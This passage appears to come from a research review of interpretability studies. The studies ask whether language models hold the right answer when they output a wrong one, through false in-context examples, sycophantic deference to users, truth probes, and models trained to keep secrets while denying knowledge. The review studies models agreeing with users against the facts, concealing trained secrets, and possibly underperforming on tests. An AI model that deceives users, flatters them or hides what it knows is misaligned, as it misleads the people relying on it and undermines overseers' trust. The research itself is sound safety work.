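Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, produced wrong answers without any fine-tuning. They gave models a series of worked examples with consistently wrong labels, such as sports labelled as animals, and then asked for the label of a new item. With the logit lens, they could also read the answer that the model favoured partway through its layers. These are the average accuracies of GPT-J over 14 sets of texts:

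| Examples in the prompt | First 16 layers only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 64.0% | 65.5% |
| False | 47.7% | 37.4% |

When the prompt contained false examples, the model was about ten points more accurate if it stopped at layer 16. The researchers call this overthinking. They traced much of it to attention heads in later layers that copy the false labels. Removing five of these heads closed 38.9 percent of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with false ones.

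The first column shows that false examples had already caused a 16-point loss by layer 16, so the correct answer was partly lost there too. Stopping early recovered only about 37 percent of the total loss. The benefit was much smaller in two other models, at 2.7 points for GPT2-XL and 0.9 for GPT-NeoX. Because the examples applied the wrong labels consistently, a model that followed them was continuing the pattern in its prompt, which is normally the purpose of such examples.

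### Where a user's opinion enters

Users can cause similar errors by stating a wrong opinion. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave models multiple-choice questions along with a user's stated belief in a wrong option. Seven models of similar size, most with about 7 billion parameters, chose that option 63.7 percent of the time on average. This figure includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway.

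When the user gave no opinion, Llama 3.1 8B began to favour the right answer at around layers 16 to 19. When the user gave one, the model began to favour the user's answer at about the same depth and never strongly preferred the right one. These measurements suggest that the model did not first find the right answer and then discard it, although the paper's title implies that it did. The pattern also differs from GPT-J's overthinking and from the injection experiments in which the probability of "yes" rose in the middle layers and fell in the last few.

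Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, tested this by changing the hidden states. They used only questions that a model answered correctly without an opinion in the prompt and wrongly with one. They copied the last token's hidden state from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying began to restore the right answer at about layer 12, so the opinion must already have been affecting the hidden state there. For comparison, they swapped the letters of two options instead of adding an opinion, and copying then had no effect until layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer.

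The user's opinion therefore arrives before the answer. The attention heads that carried the opinion strongly encoded the user's answer but not the right one, and the heads that retrieve answers encoded whichever answer the model then gave. When the researchers switched off a small set of the opinion heads, most of the model's agreement with the user disappeared, and its accuracy on plain questions hardly changed. The model could evidently retrieve the right answer without the opinion's influence, but there is little sign that it did so while the opinion was steering it toward a different one.

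When a user only asks "Are you sure?" after the model has given the right answer, a different set of attention heads suppresses that answer in favour of a new one. This is closer to an override, but the right answer isn't hidden, because the user has already seen it.

### Whether models register the error

Pandey (2026) argues in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* that models detect a user's mistake even when they agree with it. Pandey ranked the attention heads of twelve models by how much their output differed between true and false statements, and again by how much it differed between right and wrong user opinions. The two rankings shared a median of 67 percent of their top heads. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised agreement with wrong opinions from 28 to 81 percent, while the model's accuracy in judging plain statements stayed at about 70 percent.

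This is good evidence that the heads help Gemma resist wrong opinions. But the increase in agreement has to come from questions on which the model used to resist, while Pandey's conclusion is about the other 28 percent, where it agreed with the user even though the heads were working. The experiment doesn't show that the heads signalled an error in those cases. Switching them off also didn't affect the model's judgement of plain statements, which is puzzling if they signal that a statement is false. Either the model has another way to judge plain statements, or the heads carry something else, such as disagreement with the user. Pandey also reports unchanged accuracy for Qwen3-8B, but it was 50 percent before and after, which is chance level for true-or-false judgements.

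If a model represented its deferential answers in the same way as other falsehoods, an ordinary truth probe should detect them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested this on questions where Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer to match a user who claimed expertise. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUC of about 0.55, barely above chance. In a comparison of two Llama 70B models, the probes' AUC was 0.74 on the one that had not been trained as an assistant and 0.62 on the one that had.

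A probe can also fail in a way that looks like evidence of suppression. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) describes a probe trained to identify the right answer, using prompts that put no pressure on the model. When a group of anonymous speakers pressed the model to give a wrong answer, the model gave in 81 percent of the time, and the probe's accuracy at the last layer fell to 18.3 percent, below the 25 percent expected by chance. We would expect this from a probe that tracks the answer the model is about to give, as in the game with the ally and the rival.

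Probes for deference may not transfer from facts to opinions either. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a probe trained to recognise when Llama 3.1 8B deferred on facts had an AUC of 0.91 on facts but only 0.61 on opinions. For Gemma 3 12B, the AUC fell only from 0.98 to 0.91.

### Lucky answers and changed estimates

All these experiments treat a right answer given without pressure as proof of knowledge, but some right answers are guesses, and guesses are probably easier to change. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 40. It gets about 70 right, ten of them by luck. If a user's wrong opinion changes 10 percent of the known answers and 80 percent of the lucky ones, 14 answers will change from right to wrong, and eight of those will have been guesses.

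In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B questions from TruthfulQA and then expressed doubt about each answer. The model changed about 41 percent of its right answers to wrong ones and about 23 percent of its wrong answers to right ones. Because it changed answers in both directions, it probably had no firm answer to many of these questions.

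A model might also change its answer because its estimate of the truth has changed. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models on questions they could answer correctly. The models adopted a wrong answer more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. They also deferred to the user about as much when told that only an independent grader would see the reply. The researchers conclude that the models give too much weight to claims in the prompt, and that a wish for the user's approval explains less than people usually assume. On this view, a model that adopts a wrong answer need not be concealing a better one.

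The test with the grader is weaker evidence than the comparison of sources. In both versions, the prompt told the model that only factual correctness would count, which may have removed any incentive to please the user even when the user could see the answer. A tendency to agree, learned from human ratings, could also persist when the user can't see the answer. But deference to users is strongly linked to deference to other sources. Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21 percent of the time and that of a trustworthy source 27 percent, compared with 78 and 98 percent for Sonnet 5. In open models, removing the weights that supported deference also made the models less likely to accept reliable corrections.

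### Models trained to keep a secret

There is stronger evidence that a model knows a fact when it uses the fact while denying that it knows it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to do this. Models in the first family give hints about a secret word but never say it, and those in the second follow a coded instruction without revealing it. Models in the third answer personal questions as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) but deny knowing the user's gender.

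To check that the models had learned the gender, the researchers asked two-option questions whose right answer depended on it. The original model scored close to chance unless the prompt stated the gender, in which case it did about as well as the trained model did without being told. The learned gender therefore influences the trained model's answers, which a probe alone could not show.

The researchers then gave another language model, the auditor, different kinds of evidence and asked it to guess the secret. The logit lens helped, as did a method that breaks hidden states into interpretable features. But the most effective techniques needed no access to hidden states. In one, the researchers began the secret-keeping model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue. A model can therefore withhold a fact when asked directly and still reveal it under slightly different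 conditions. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, showed that methods with and without access to hidden states could both uncover a single secret word.

Teaching a model a secret with a few hundred examples may leave unusually clear traces in its hidden states. Cywiński and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data of the models with a secret word or gender. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) avoids the problem by using Chinese models that already censor some subjects. *Did you lie?* (2026) uses 13 specially trained models that describe a hidden behaviour in their written reasoning but deny it when asked. The reasoning is direct evidence that the model had access to the information, but the tests don't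 include models trained to evade the detector.

### Three explanations of disagreement

Most errors come from models that nobody trained to make them. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) studied such errors in GPT2-XL and GPT-J and distinguished three ways a probe and a model's output can disagree.

| Explanation | Output | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | confidently wrong | unsure |
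| "Deception" | confidently wrong | confidently right |
| Heterogeneity | more accurate on some questions | more accurate on others |

Confabulation and heterogeneity covered most of the disagreements. "Deception" was rare on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from web searches, and on SciQ, a set of science questions. It accounted for a notable share only on CREAK, a set of true and false claims, where the probe also made many errors of its own. These are the accuracies for GPT-J:

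| Questions | Output | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The combined score is a weighted average of the two probabilities. On SciQ it beats the probe by almost two points, so the output must contain information that the probe misses. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the hidden states contain the answer and the output merely omits it.

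Even the "deception" on CREAK may only reflect a model giving nearly every true-or-false claim the same answer, as Qwen3-0.6B did on logic problems. That would explain the accuracy of 50.4 percent. About half of the answers would be wrong, many of them confidently, so any good probe would seem to detect deception. A new threshold might remove most of these cases. Liu and colleagues used one prompt format for each test and expect a better one to change the mix of explanations, especially on CREAK.

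They also fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers so that the model, like the probe, learned from examples. The fine-tuned model scored 6.9 points higher than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 higher on CREAK, but 1.7 lower on BoolQ. Much of the probe's original advantage could therefore have come from being trained on examples.

### From trained errors to ordinary ones

A quirky model has the right answer because it was trained to give it when the prompt names Alice, and the name in the prompt determines which answer it gives. When an ordinary model makes an error, it may not have the right answer, and there may be no similar cue that controls its answer. Success on quirky models shows how often a method finds the right answer when the model has it, but the likelihood ratio also depends on how often the method favours the right answer when the model doesn't have it.

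Suppose a probe favours the right answer in 90 percent of cases where the model knows it. On a two-option question, chance alone would favour the right answer 50 percent of the time. Unless the probe does worse than chance when the model doesn't know the answer, it therefore favours the right answer at most 1.8 times as often when the model knows it as when it doesn't. At that ratio, one such result would raise the probability that the model knows the answer from 50 to about 64 percent. The ratio is lower if the probe can also use the wording or plausibility of the options.

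Evidence that a model has the right answer does not show that it intends to mislead when it gives a wrong one. In the quirky models' questions about capitals, the prompt asks whether Bob thinks that a city is the capital. Answering "yes" for the largest city correctly reports what Bob thinks, although a probe for the truth would disagree. Liu and colleagues define "deception" only by how confident the probe and the output are. They point out that human deception involves a model of another person's mind, and they do not claim that GPT2-XL or GPT-J intended to mislead anyone. Similarly, a model that scores below its ability on a test may not be underperforming deliberately.
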